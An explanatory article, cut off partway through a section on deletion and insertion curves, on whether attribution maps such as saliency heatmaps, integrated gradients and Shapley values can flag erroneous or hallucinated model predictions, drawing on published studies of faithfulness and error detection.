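# Does agreement between an attribution map and a model's output flag erroneous or hallucinated predictions?

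## What is an attribution map, and in what ways can it agree with an output?

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The parts may be pixels, words or retrieved passages. Scores drawn over a photograph form a heatmap, also called a saliency map, with the influential regions in bright colours. Researchers devised such maps to explain and debug models. Some have since tried using them to detect errors, on the idea that an output may be wrong if the map does not fit it.

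An example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the idea look attractive. A classifier trained to separate wolves from huskies labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The heatmap highlighted patches of snow and left the dog grey. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately caused this error by training the classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Similar failures also occur unintentionally. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes classifiers that associate wood with nails because wood often appears in the background of pictures of nails.

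The question is whether someone who cannot tell a husky from a wolf could have learned from the attribution map that the model's answer was suspect. That depends on how one computes the map and on what counts as agreement between the map and the output.

### How the scores come about

The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel is the change in the "wolf" score for a tiny change in that pixel. One backward pass through the network yields it for all the pixels at once. It fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This f climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, although x is the only thing the output depends on. Their remedy,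 integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input x′, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from x′ to x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. The choice of neutral input strongly affects the scores. If x′ is a black image, for example, a black pixel scores zero however the network uses it.

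Class activation maps are coarser. A convolutional network, long the standard kind of image classifier, computes stacks of feature maps, small grids whose values rise where some pattern such as fur or an ear occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, average the gradient of the class score over each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and add up the weighted maps:

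$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU discards regions that count against the class. For VGG-16, a widely used network, the result is a 14-by-14 grid stretched over the photograph, which can pick out the dog's head but barely its whiskers. The older CAM method took its weights from the network's final layer, so it worked for only one network design (Cai, 2025, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*).

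Another way to make an attribution map is to alter parts of the input and measure how the output changes, without looking inside the network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a picture of a pomeranian with a ball. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped and the top label became "tennis ball". For text, *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines a word's score as the probability of the output with the word intact minus its probability with the word altered, which takes N extra runs for N words. The husky heatmap came from LIME, a related method. LIME greys out random sets of patches, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. Each patch's coefficient is its score. *Explaining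 by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) puts 26 methods into one framework, which defines each method by how it removes a part of the input, which output it measures and how it summarises the part's influence.

Covering one part at a time misleads when parts back each other up. Hide one of two dogs and the label may survive, so each dog in its turn looks unimportant. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, deal with this by adding the parts one by one in every possible order and averaging the change each part makes on arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the standard formula:

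$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

Here F is the set of all parts and f(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present. Lundberg and Lee consider explanations in which the output is a constant plus one number per part. They show that only Shapley values meet three conditions together: the numbers and the constant add up to the output, absent parts get zero, and a part's score never falls when its contribution grows. The number of runs needed to calculate the values exactly doubles with each extra part, so in practice software estimates them from a sample.

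The uniqueness proof is less conclusive than it sounds. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and zeros as the neutral input. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the 1, while the Shapley calculation credits half to each number. Both answers follow from respectable axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

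Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, keeping the total the same at every layer down to the pixels. The rule that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) derive in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. Inputs that contributed 3 and 1 receive three quarters and one quarter of the relevance, while an input whose contribution has the opposite sign from the others receives a negative share.

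Variants exist for transformers, the networks behind language models. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one called AttnLRP, which relaxes the strict conservation of the total, in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They pass back the difference between the score of a wrong token (a word or piece of a word) and the score of a correct alternative. Such a map for the husky would show which evidence supported "wolf" over "husky", and evidence that supports both equally, such as fur, would cancel out.

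A transformer's attention weights can also be read as an attribution map. Each layer builds a token's representation as a weighted sum of vectors from other tokens, and the weights look like importance scores. But a large weight on a vector contributes nothing to the output if later layers ignore that vector. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, concluded that standard attention weights should not be treated as explanations. "Attention is not not Explanation", a reply that *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) cites alongside the original, challenged their assumptions. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, take a middle course by combining attention-based weights with gradients.

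### Four measurements that go by the name of agreement

Suppose the husky photograph has four patches, with invented scores. The two snow patches score 0.4 each, and the two dog patches score 0.1 each. Does this map agree with the output "wolf"?

One way to test the map is to cover the two snow patches and run the classifier again. The map has *removal agreement* if the "wolf" score drops sharply, or if the score stays high when only the snow remains. Here the agreement would be high because the classifier does rely on the snow, even though the label is wrong. Removal agreement measures whether the map reflects what the model relies on, and researchers use the same measurement to evaluate maps.

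*Location agreement* compares the map with the location of the object the output names, or of the evidence a person would use. Only 0.2 of the attribution falls on the dog, so location agreement is poor and the check flags the prediction, as it should. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss measuring location agreement as the share of attribution inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Selvaraju and colleagues use the "pointing game", which counts a hit if the map's highest point lies on the object. They also correlate maps with records of where people looked to answer a question about a picture.

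All of these need a reference location, which a person or a second program has to supply because in ordinary use nobody has drawn one. Outlining the true object requires knowing the right answer, while outlining whatever the label names can make a wrong answer look well founded. A companion paper, also titled *Grad-CAM* (2016), shows a photograph of a volcano that a network labelled "sandbar" based on the foreground. The same network's map for "volcano" falls on the volcano. Anyone who checked the "sandbar" map against a plausible stretch of foreground would have found nothing wrong.

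Models that write text have a further place to draw on, namely their own earlier words. *Source reliance* is the share of an output's attribution that falls on the material it should come from:

$$\text{source reliance} = \frac{\text{attribution on the source}}{\text{attribution on the source} + \text{attribution on the model's earlier words}}$$

Scores can be negative, so one takes absolute values or keeps only the positive scores before dividing. The measure doesn't apply to the husky classifier, which produces no text. But suppose a captioning model describes the same photograph as "a wolf in the snow". When it reaches "snow", the words "a wolf in the" already make that continuation likely, so the model could produce it with little help from the picture. If 0.3 of the attribution for "snow" falls on the image and 0.7 on the preceding words, source reliance is 0.3, even though "snow" is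 correct. For longer answers, Wu and colleagues describe computing a map for each output word and then aggregating the maps, but a single invented date can easily go unnoticed in the aggregate.

*Map shape* is often reported as agreement, although it doesn't compare the map with anything. It summarises only the scores, typically by how concentrated they are. A common measure is entropy, −Σ aᵢ log₂ aᵢ for scores that sum to 1, which is zero when one part has the whole score and largest when all parts share it equally. The husky map has an entropy of about 1.72 bits out of a possible 2. Swapping the scores, so that each dog patch gets 0.4 and each snow patch 0.1, raises location agreement from 0.2 to 0.8 but leaves the entropy unchanged. A diffuse map may still be associated with error, but for reasons unrelated to whether the map highlights the right place.

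### Errors, hallucinations and faithful maps

For a classifier, an error is a label that differs from the reference label. In generated text, a hallucination is, broadly, output that the source does not support or that is factually false. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, sorts hallucinations by their relation to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a document puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary puts it in Rome. An extrinsic hallucination adds a claim that the source does not support, as when a summary of an article about Paris says the city is home to Europe's largest rainforest. Whether added content is acceptable also depends on the task, since a story may include additions that a translation should not.

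An output can be true even if its source doesn't support it, as when a summary adds a true fact that is missing from the document. An accurate summary of a mistaken document is supported but false. Source reliance is relevant to whether an output is supported, and only indirectly to whether it is true. Two studies that both report detecting "hallucinations" may therefore have been looking for different things, one for unsupported claims and the other for false ones.

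Faithfulness, by contrast, is a property of the map. Selvaraju and colleagues define it as the ability to explain accurately the function the model has learned. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for a local version, in which the explanation matches the model's behaviour near the input. Neither definition requires the model's prediction to be correct. The husky heatmap is faithful even though the label is wrong. A heatmap that traced the dog's outline would have looked more reassuring but would have misrepresented what the model relied on. Cai criticises several CAM variants for conflating the ability to locate objects with the ability to explain.

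This confusion makes it harder to use attribution maps to flag errors. When attribution falls outside the object, either the model used the wrong part of the image or the method highlighted a part the model did not use. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the model's errors from the attribution method's, so they argued from axioms instead. The model may also have used relevant context. In their map for a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution falls on the leaf beneath it, and a leaf is fair evidence for a butterfly.

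### Scoring the alarm

An error detector is any score that ranks outputs by how likely they are to be wrong, such as one minus the location agreement or the entropy of the map. The usual measure of its quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

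AUROC does not reflect how common errors are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a detector at some threshold flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones. It raises 80 true alarms and 180 false ones. Its recall, the share of errors it catches, is 80%, and its precision, the share of alarms that are justified, is 31%. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, the same detector raises 8 true alarms and 198 false ones, and precision falls to 4%. AUROC is the same in both cases because it depends only on the two flagging rates across thresholds. Someone who has to check every alarm by hand will care much more about precision at a fixed recall than about AUROC.

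AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall. When wrong outputs are the target, random guessing scores the base rate, which is 0.10 if 10% of outputs are wrong and 0.01 if 1% are. An AUPRC of 0.30 is therefore three times the guessing score in the first case and thirty times in the second. If a study instead treats right outputs as the target and 90% of outputs are right, guessing scores 0.90.

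Whether a map is worth having depends on how it compares with the confidence baseline, an error detector built only from the model's output probabilities. For a classifier, this can be one minus the probability of the chosen label; for text, it can be the average negative log-probability of the tokens. Gumaan lists such uncertainty among the warning signs of hallucination, but cautions that raw probabilities are often badly calibrated, so outputs given 90% may be right far less often. However, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so miscalibration that preserves this order doesn't affect it. The probabilities also require no extra computation, while integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 calls to the network for each map, according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

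Some attribution maps already contain the model's confidence. By completeness, integrated gradients computed for the probability of "wolf" sum to that probability minus the probability for the black image, which is usually close to zero. A detector given the unnormalised scores is therefore also given the model's confidence, or close to it. Removal scores also depend on confidence, because covering the snow cannot lower the probability of "wolf" by more than its original value, so low-confidence outputs can show only small drops. A map-based detector might therefore reach a respectable AUROC without adding any information beyond the confidence. To show that the map adds something, the detector has to beat the confidence baseline on the same outputs, or a detector given both the confidence and the map has to do better on fresh data than one given the confidence alone.

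## Why would a mismatch point to an error, and when would it not?

A map can improve on the confidence baseline only if wrong outputs tend to come with different maps from right ones. There is a plain reason to expect this. The thing that makes a photograph a picture of a husky is the dog. A classifier that draws on the dog's features has evidence that bears on the label, and it will usually be right. One that draws on the snow will be right only as often as snow and the label happen to go together. Wrong outputs should therefore rest on irrelevant evidence, or on too little evidence, more often than right outputs do. If the map shows what the output rests on, and a reference location marks the relevant evidence, then a map that misses the reference raises the odds of an error. Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase:

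$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{miss})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{miss})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{miss}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{miss}\mid\text{right})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A miss is some evidence of an error whenever this ratio exceeds 1, even if many errors come with good maps.

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, tested the idea without an attribution map. They tested models that answer questions about pictures, running each question with all the objects in the picture, with only the objects relevant to the question, and with only the irrelevant ones. An answer counted as well grounded if it stayed the same when only the relevant objects remained and changed when only the irrelevant ones did. OSCAR+, the most accurate of the ten systems, got 23% of its well-grounded answers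 wrong and 33% of the rest. Across the ten systems, this gap in error rates ranged from about 4 to 16 percentage points. Poor grounding was therefore linked to error, but only weakly. Nearly three quarters of OSCAR+'s answers failed the grounding test, and two thirds of those were correct.

The gap in error rates between answers with and without good grounding grew on a test set where the usual answer to a type of question was no longer a good guess. For UpDn, an older model, the error rates were about 43% with good grounding and 47% without it on familiar data, and about 57% and 70% on the shifted data. A model can do well without using the picture as long as the usual answers fit the questions, but bad grounding leads to more errors when they stop fitting.

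### A faithful map also explains a wrong decision

The main objection to the argument is that a faithful map, like the husky heatmap, explains the decision the model made, so it matches a wrong decision as well as it matches a right one. Cai holds that explanation methods should uncover the model's decision-making for both correct and incorrect predictions, and therefore computes maps for the predicted label rather than the true one.

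In Cai's example, ResNet-18, a small image classifier, labelled a tiger shark as a hammerhead. The heatmap for "hammerhead" highlights the shark's tail. Cai suggests that the tail resembled a hammerhead's, in which case the map explains the mistake well. The map would also pass most checks of location agreement, since the tail is part of the shark. Cai still expects a user to become suspicious, because the maps for correctly labelled sharks cover the whole body. But the user would already need to know either what maps for correct answers usually look like or that people recognise a hammerhead by its head. A user who knows how to recognise a hammerhead can probably see from the photograph that the label is wrong.

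In a different case, a classifier labelled a jay a little blue heron. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) explains such decisions with short phrases instead of heatmaps. The method turns each candidate phrase into a direction in the classifier's internal feature space and measures how fast the score for the predicted class rises in that direction. For the jay, the top phrase was "wetland habitat", and most of the heron photographs in the training data do show wetlands. The phrase explains the decision convincingly, but it describes the background, so a check that requires the evidence to lie on the bird would flag the error. The same check would also flag a correct prediction if the classifier had recognised a real heron by its marsh.

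Yamauchi and colleagues also offer some evidence that explanations don't become less faithful when the model is wrong. For ResNet-18, the top three phrases had an average influence of 0.132 on a general sample of 1,000 images and 0.190 on 100 misclassified ones. Average influence was higher on the misclassified images for all five classifiers they tested. Their method selects phrases by this same score, which inflates the absolute values. Still, if wrong decisions lacked a coherent basis, we would expect lower scores on the misclassified images.

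### Eight combinations of map and output

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, sorted the possibilities systematically. Let S be the set of pixels or words that the map highlights and G the set that a person has marked as relevant. They compute three overlaps:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|G\cup S|},\qquad \text{ground truth coverage}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|G|},\qquad \text{saliency coverage}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|S|}$$

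Intersection over union (IoU) is high only if the map and the object nearly coincide. Ground truth coverage is high if the map covers the whole object, and saliency coverage is high if the map stays within it. Combining these three measures with whether the output was right gives eight patterns, which Boggust and colleagues illustrate with a photograph classifier and LIME maps.

| Overlap | Right output | Wrong output |
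|---|---|---|
| Regions nearly coincide | *Human aligned*: the truck, for "trailer truck" | *Confuser*: a moped, for "motor scooter" |
| Map covers only part of the marked region | *Sufficient subset*: a tyre, for "tractor" | *Insufficient subset*: the faces of dogs in a shopping cart, for "whippet" |
| Map covers the object and its surroundings | *Context dependent*: streetcar and tracks, for "streetcar" | *Context confusion*: a truck and the field beside it, for "harvester" |
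| Little or no overlap | *Sufficient context*: the rider's helmet, for "snowmobile" | *Distractor*: a church dome behind a moped, for "church" |

Right and wrong outputs can both have any degree of overlap, so a single map is not enough to tell whether its output is correct. An error detector based on overlap works only to the extent that wrong outputs tend to have less overlap than right ones.

The marked region in the table is the object that the true label names. If one instead marked the object that the output names, the church dome would match "church" perfectly, and the dogs' faces would match "whippet". Both pictures contain the thing named, and Boggust and colleagues attribute the church case to a known flaw of ImageNet, the benchmark the photographs come from, which gives one label to pictures of several objects. The moped case, where the output was "motor scooter", is a dispute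 about names. Some of what a benchmark counts as error is therefore not something anyone would want flagged.

### Errors that leave no mismatch

Location agreement shows where the evidence is, but not how the model used it. In another of Boggust and colleagues' examples, a classifier labelled an English setter a Dalmatian because of the black and white spots on its face, even though the map lies entirely on the dog. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, describe a similar possibility, a model that recognises apples only by their colour because every apple in its training data was red. Its maps would fall on the apple each time, but it would fail to recognise green apples.

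Two models can use the same part of a picture and disagree. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) looks for the smallest set of pixels that accounts for each classification, and shows a case in which two models relied on sets of similar size and location but gave different labels. At most one of those labels can match the reference label, and the location of the pixels doesn't show which. Vision-language models make the same kind of mistake. Several of those tested in *VISTAQA* (2026) located a blue vehicle accurately but said it was to the right of a truck instead of ahead of it.

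For language models, the comparable failure is false knowledge. Suppose a model has learned that the capital of Australia is Sydney. When asked for the capital, it draws on the words "capital" and "Australia", just as a model that had learned the correct answer would. The error is in the association stored in the model's weights, which an attribution map over the input cannot show. Supplying a document does not remove the problem, because a model that copies a mistake from the document still relies entirely on its source.

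### Right answers that get flagged

A mismatch is a false alarm when the model relies on a shortcut that still gives the right answer. Bang and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with a small square in one corner whose colour matched the digit. The classifier got 99.6% of similar test images right, but the highest point of the attribution map lay on the digit in only 4.8% of them. A check that flagged an image whenever that point lay off the digit would flag about 95% of the test set. Only 0.4% of the images were misclassified, so at best about one flag in 240 would be correct.

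When Bang and colleagues randomised the colours, the classifier's accuracy fell to 46%, so the mismatch was a good reason to distrust the classifier. It would still be little help in telling right outputs from wrong ones, because a model that relies on the square every time produces much the same map whether the square leads it to the right digit or the wrong one. For that, the mismatch has to be present for some inputs and absent for others. Boggust and colleagues report a medical example. A dermatologist reviewed the maps of a melanoma classifier and found many benign lesions that the classifier had labelled correctly from coloured artefacts beside them. The classifier had also relied on something other than the lesion for some of its wrong outputs. After seeing how many images fell into these two groups, the dermatologist said "I would discard the model". That is a sensible conclusion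 about the model, but the mismatch occurred with right outputs as well as wrong ones.

A mismatch can also arise because the model uses relevant context or because the reference region is too narrow. Bang and colleagues trained three classifiers to detect smiles, each 92% or 93% accurate. The attribution map peaked on the mouth in 84% of the photographs for one classifier, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which relied more on the nose. Bang and colleagues regard several parts of the face as valid evidence of a smile. They also trained a classifier on photographs in which hair colour gave away the answer, and its maps never peaked on the mouth. Checking only whether the map peaks on the mouth would barely distinguish this classifier from the one that relied more on the nose, but the hair-colour classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 66% on photographs with hair colour balanced.

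Reference annotations can also leave out valid evidence. Reich and colleagues mention questions about the colour of a soccer player's jersey where the annotation marks only one player. A model that uses a teammate's jersey to identify the colour has relied on good evidence but will look badly grounded.

### What a flag is worth

A reasonably strong association between mismatch and error can still produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the map misses the object in 40% of the wrong outputs and 15% of the right ones. The check therefore flags 40 wrong outputs and 135 right ones. The likelihood ratio is 2.7, and 22.9% of flagged outputs are wrong, more than twice the overall error rate of 10%. The other 77.1% of flags are false alarms, and the check misses 60 of the 100 errors.

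Now suppose that 40% of the maps are noise, unrelated to what the model used, and that a noise map misses the object half the time. The miss rates become

$$0.6\times 40\%+0.4\times 50\%=44\%\ \text{(wrong)},\qquad 0.6\times 15\%+0.4\times 50\%=29\%\ \text{(right)}$$

The check now flags 44 wrong outputs and 261 right ones, so only 14.4% of flags are correct. Someone who follows up every flag has to inspect 305 outputs to find 44 errors, when 305 random outputs would contain about 30. The noise has hardly changed the number of errors caught, but it has added many false alarms because right outputs far outnumber wrong ones.

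In real data, a mismatch can be weaker evidence of error than in the first of these invented cases. In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (2022), three people judged the heatmaps of a classifier that sorted photographs into men and women. They called a map reasonable if it highlighted the details needed for the answer and nothing irrelevant. Of the 134 wrong outputs, 101 had unreasonable maps, but so did 310 of the 616 right ones. The classifier was therefore wrong on 24.6% of the photographs with unreasonable maps, compared with 17.9% of the whole test set. The likelihood ratio was 1.5, about the same as in the invented case with the noise.

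The same researchers also trained a version of the classifier to match its highlights to those an annotator had drawn. Accuracy barely changed, from 82.1% to 82.9%, but 94 of the 128 wrong outputs now had reasonable maps, so the flags caught only 27% of the errors, down from 75%. A flag was still correct 24.6% of the time. This is one small dataset with a few judges, but it illustrates how training a model to produce sensible maps can remove the mismatch from its errors without correcting them.

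### Why a real association may add nothing to confidence

A scattered map and a wrong label can occur together because both result from a hard input, such as a blurred or unusual photograph. The model's confidence may already reflect that difficulty.

In another invented case, 800 of 1,000 inputs are clear and 200 are blurred. The model gets 5% of the clear inputs and 30% of the blurred ones wrong. The map misses the object in 10% of the clear inputs and 50% of the blurred ones, regardless of whether the output is right. A check that flags these misses would flag 34 of the 100 wrong outputs and 146 of the 900 right ones. Flagged outputs are wrong 18.9% of the time, nearly double the overall rate of 10%, so a study that looked only at maps and errors would report a clear association. But within each group, flagged and unflagged outputs are equally likely to be wrong, at 5% for clear inputs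 and 30% for blurred ones. Once the confidence score separates the clear inputs from the blurred ones, the map adds no information about errors.

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found that uncertainty does affect maps in this way. They worked mainly with tables of measurements, such as the chemical properties of wines or the shapes of beans, and measured a model's uncertainty by how much the predictions of its component models varied. In one experiment they added columns of random numbers to the data, up to ten for every real column, and retrained the models. They then computed Shapley-based attributions for 50 of the least uncertain test cases, 50 of the most uncertain and 50 chosen at random. For each case they calculated the signal mass, the share of the total absolute attribution that fell on the real columns:

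$$\text{signal mass}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{real}}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i}|\phi_i|}$$

Attributions for the least uncertain cases stayed mostly on the real columns, while attributions for the most uncertain cases shifted substantially towards the random numbers, with the random selection in between. In photographs of tomato leaves, the maps for low-uncertainty images highlighted veins or diseased patches, while the maps for high-uncertainty images were diffuse even before the researchers added noise.

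Mikriukov and colleagues used uncertainty, not the map, to select the cases where attribution drifted toward a column of random numbers. They also propose using uncertainty to decide whether a map is worth computing. In one of their set-ups, estimating the uncertainty takes 50 runs of the model and a LIME explanation takes 5,000. One could still read the drift as support for using the map as an alarm, because attribution to random numbers is a clear mismatch. The experiment doesn't settle the question, since it relates maps to uncertainty rather than to errors. It also measures uncertainty by the variation among component models, which carries more information than the single output probability usually used as the confidence baseline, so a map might still add something to that baseline.

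The meaning of the drift is also somewhat unclear. Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that maps for uncertain inputs are less faithful, partly because removing the top-ranked columns changed uncertain predictions less than confident ones. But confident predictions have more room to drop, so part of that difference could arise even if the maps were equally faithful. The drift could also accurately show that the model uses random numbers when the real columns give it little information.

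This problem especially affects map shape, because hard inputs can spread a map out without moving it off the object. Map shape may be only weakly associated with error anyway. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* reports that the smallest sufficient set of pixels was on average 2.6% larger for wrong classifications on ImageNet, after allowing for differences between models. On another dataset it was 3.3% larger. Both differences are statistically significant, but neither looks big enough to identify individual errors.

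An attribution map is most useful when the model is confidently wrong because of something the map can show. If a classifier wrongly but confidently labels an animal "wolf" because of the snow around it, its probabilities give no warning, but the map highlights the snow instead of the animal. A detector can use this mismatch only if the model relies on the snow for some images and the animal for others, and if relying on the snow causes errors often enough to stand out from the cases where it leads to the right answer. The balance between those errors and correct answers can change with the data. On chest X-rays, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria found in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) that a heatmap measure improved a confidence-based detector by at most 0.011 AUROC, and that for one model the measure's relation to correctness reversed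 between hospitals.

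## How does the faithfulness of the map affect the signal?

A mismatch between the map and the output can come from an unfaithful map as well as from a bad decision, and an error detector based on the mismatch cannot distinguish the two. An unfaithful map can also hide an error by highlighting the object while the model relies on the background. Treating a mismatch as evidence about the decision therefore requires testing the attribution method first, preferably on the same kind of model and data.

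Axioms cannot replace such a test, because a map can satisfy several reasonable ones without containing any information about which pixels matter. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the example of a map with the same score for every pixel. Its scores add up to the output, it changes smoothly with the input, and it is identical for any two networks that compute the same function.

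### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what a model has learned. They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the weights of its top layer with random numbers, and computed the map again. They then randomised the remaining layers one at a time, working down to the bottom. Randomising every layer removes what the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should look very different by the end.

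Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed under the randomisation. Maps from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues first described the Guided Backprop maps as completely unaffected by the randomisation, but they withdrew that claim in a correction on their code page, *sanity checks saliency*.

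Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar. With the signs kept, however, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The signs were therefore the part of the map that responded most to changes in the model, but many heatmaps discard them, as does source reliance when computed from absolute values.

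The outline remains because each pixel's score contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which doesn't depend on the network. For a white digit on a black background, with a black image as the neutral input, this factor is zero everywhere outside the digit. All the attribution therefore falls on the digit for any network, and location agreement is perfect whether the output is right or wrong.

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks classified over 95% of the training images correctly but did no better than guessing among the ten digits on new images, so about nine in ten of those answers were wrong. The Guided Backprop map for a test image of a zero still gave positive scores to most of the digit. An inspector who checked whether the map fell on the digit would have had little reason to suspect that the model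 had learned nothing general about digits.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the randomisation results don't necessarily show a flaw in the attribution methods. If an image contains a single centred object, an untrained network may respond to that object too, so the correct maps for the trained and untrained networks may look the same. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained a handwritten digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps looked different from an untrained network's map. The same happened with pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, when only the espresso determined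 the label.

Yona and Greenfeld present example images rather than measured similarities, but the examples show that Guided Backprop can reflect the model when the task requires a choice between objects. They conclude that passing a randomisation test may be too weak a requirement to separate good methods from bad ones. Their argument gives less support for using the maps to detect errors, because photographs with one centred object are common in image classification. On those photographs, the maps of a trained and an untrained network may hardly differ, whether because of the method or the task. When the maps hardly differ, location agreement is weak evidence about the model.

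A map that ignores the model could still help find errors. An edge detector draws more lines in a cluttered photograph, so if classifiers fail more often on clutter, the entropy of an edge map might predict errors with an AUROC above 0.5. That entropy would measure the difficulty of the image, which the model's confidence may already reflect. To test for this, researchers can rerun a map-based error detector with maps from an untrained network. If the AUROC stays the same, the signal comes from the image and not from what the model learned.

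### Planting a cue

A map can depend on the model and still highlight the wrong things. Testing for this requires knowing what the model relies on, so Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, built a known cue into the data. They took photographs of easily confused bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then altered every photograph in one of the two classes, for instance by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its hue. Only the alteration predicts the label, so a model with high accuracy must be using it. Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 got more than 95% of the test images right.

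For those networks, nearly all the attribution should fall on the region where the alteration can occur. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best, with 69% of its attribution in the region on average. A random map would have scored 40%, the average share of the image that the region covered, so SHAP was about halfway between random and perfect.

Maps often highlighted a watermark that was present but did worse on photographs that the model classified by the absence of one. For those photographs, a correct map has to highlight the ordinary background where the watermark would have been. Many outputs that people would like to check also depend on something being absent, such as a scan that a model reports as clear. SHAP also worked better on conspicuous watermarks than on faint ones, although people are more likely to need help with the faint ones.

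Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights in a similar way. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A model learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy, which was possible only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. In a variant where only the articles in the first half of a review were informative, one trained model put all its attention on them. Over eleven training runs, however, their average share was 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. A striking attention map from one model is therefore weak evidence that the next model trained on the same data will produce a similar map.

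Planted cues such as watermarks and doctored articles closely resemble the shortcuts people hope a heatmap will expose, like the snow behind the wolves, although they are artificial and a method that misses them might do better on an ordinary photo of a dog. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers train a model that must use a known feature and check that the method highlights it before they apply the method to the real model.

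### Deletion and insertion curves

For a model already in use, researchers usually measure faithfulness by removal agreement. They delete the parts of the input in order of their attribution scores, highest first, and record the probability of the original output $c$ after each step. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{Deletion}=\int_0^1 P\big(c \mid x \text{ without its top-ranked fraction } f\big)\,df$$

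A faithful map puts the important parts first, so the probability collapses early and the area is small. (This area has nothing to do with AUROC.) The insertion score starts from an empty image, adds the top-ranked parts first, and measures the area in the same way:

$$\text{Insertion}=\int_0^1 P\big(c \mid \text{only the top-ranked fraction } f \text{ of } x\big)\,df$$

Here a large area is good.

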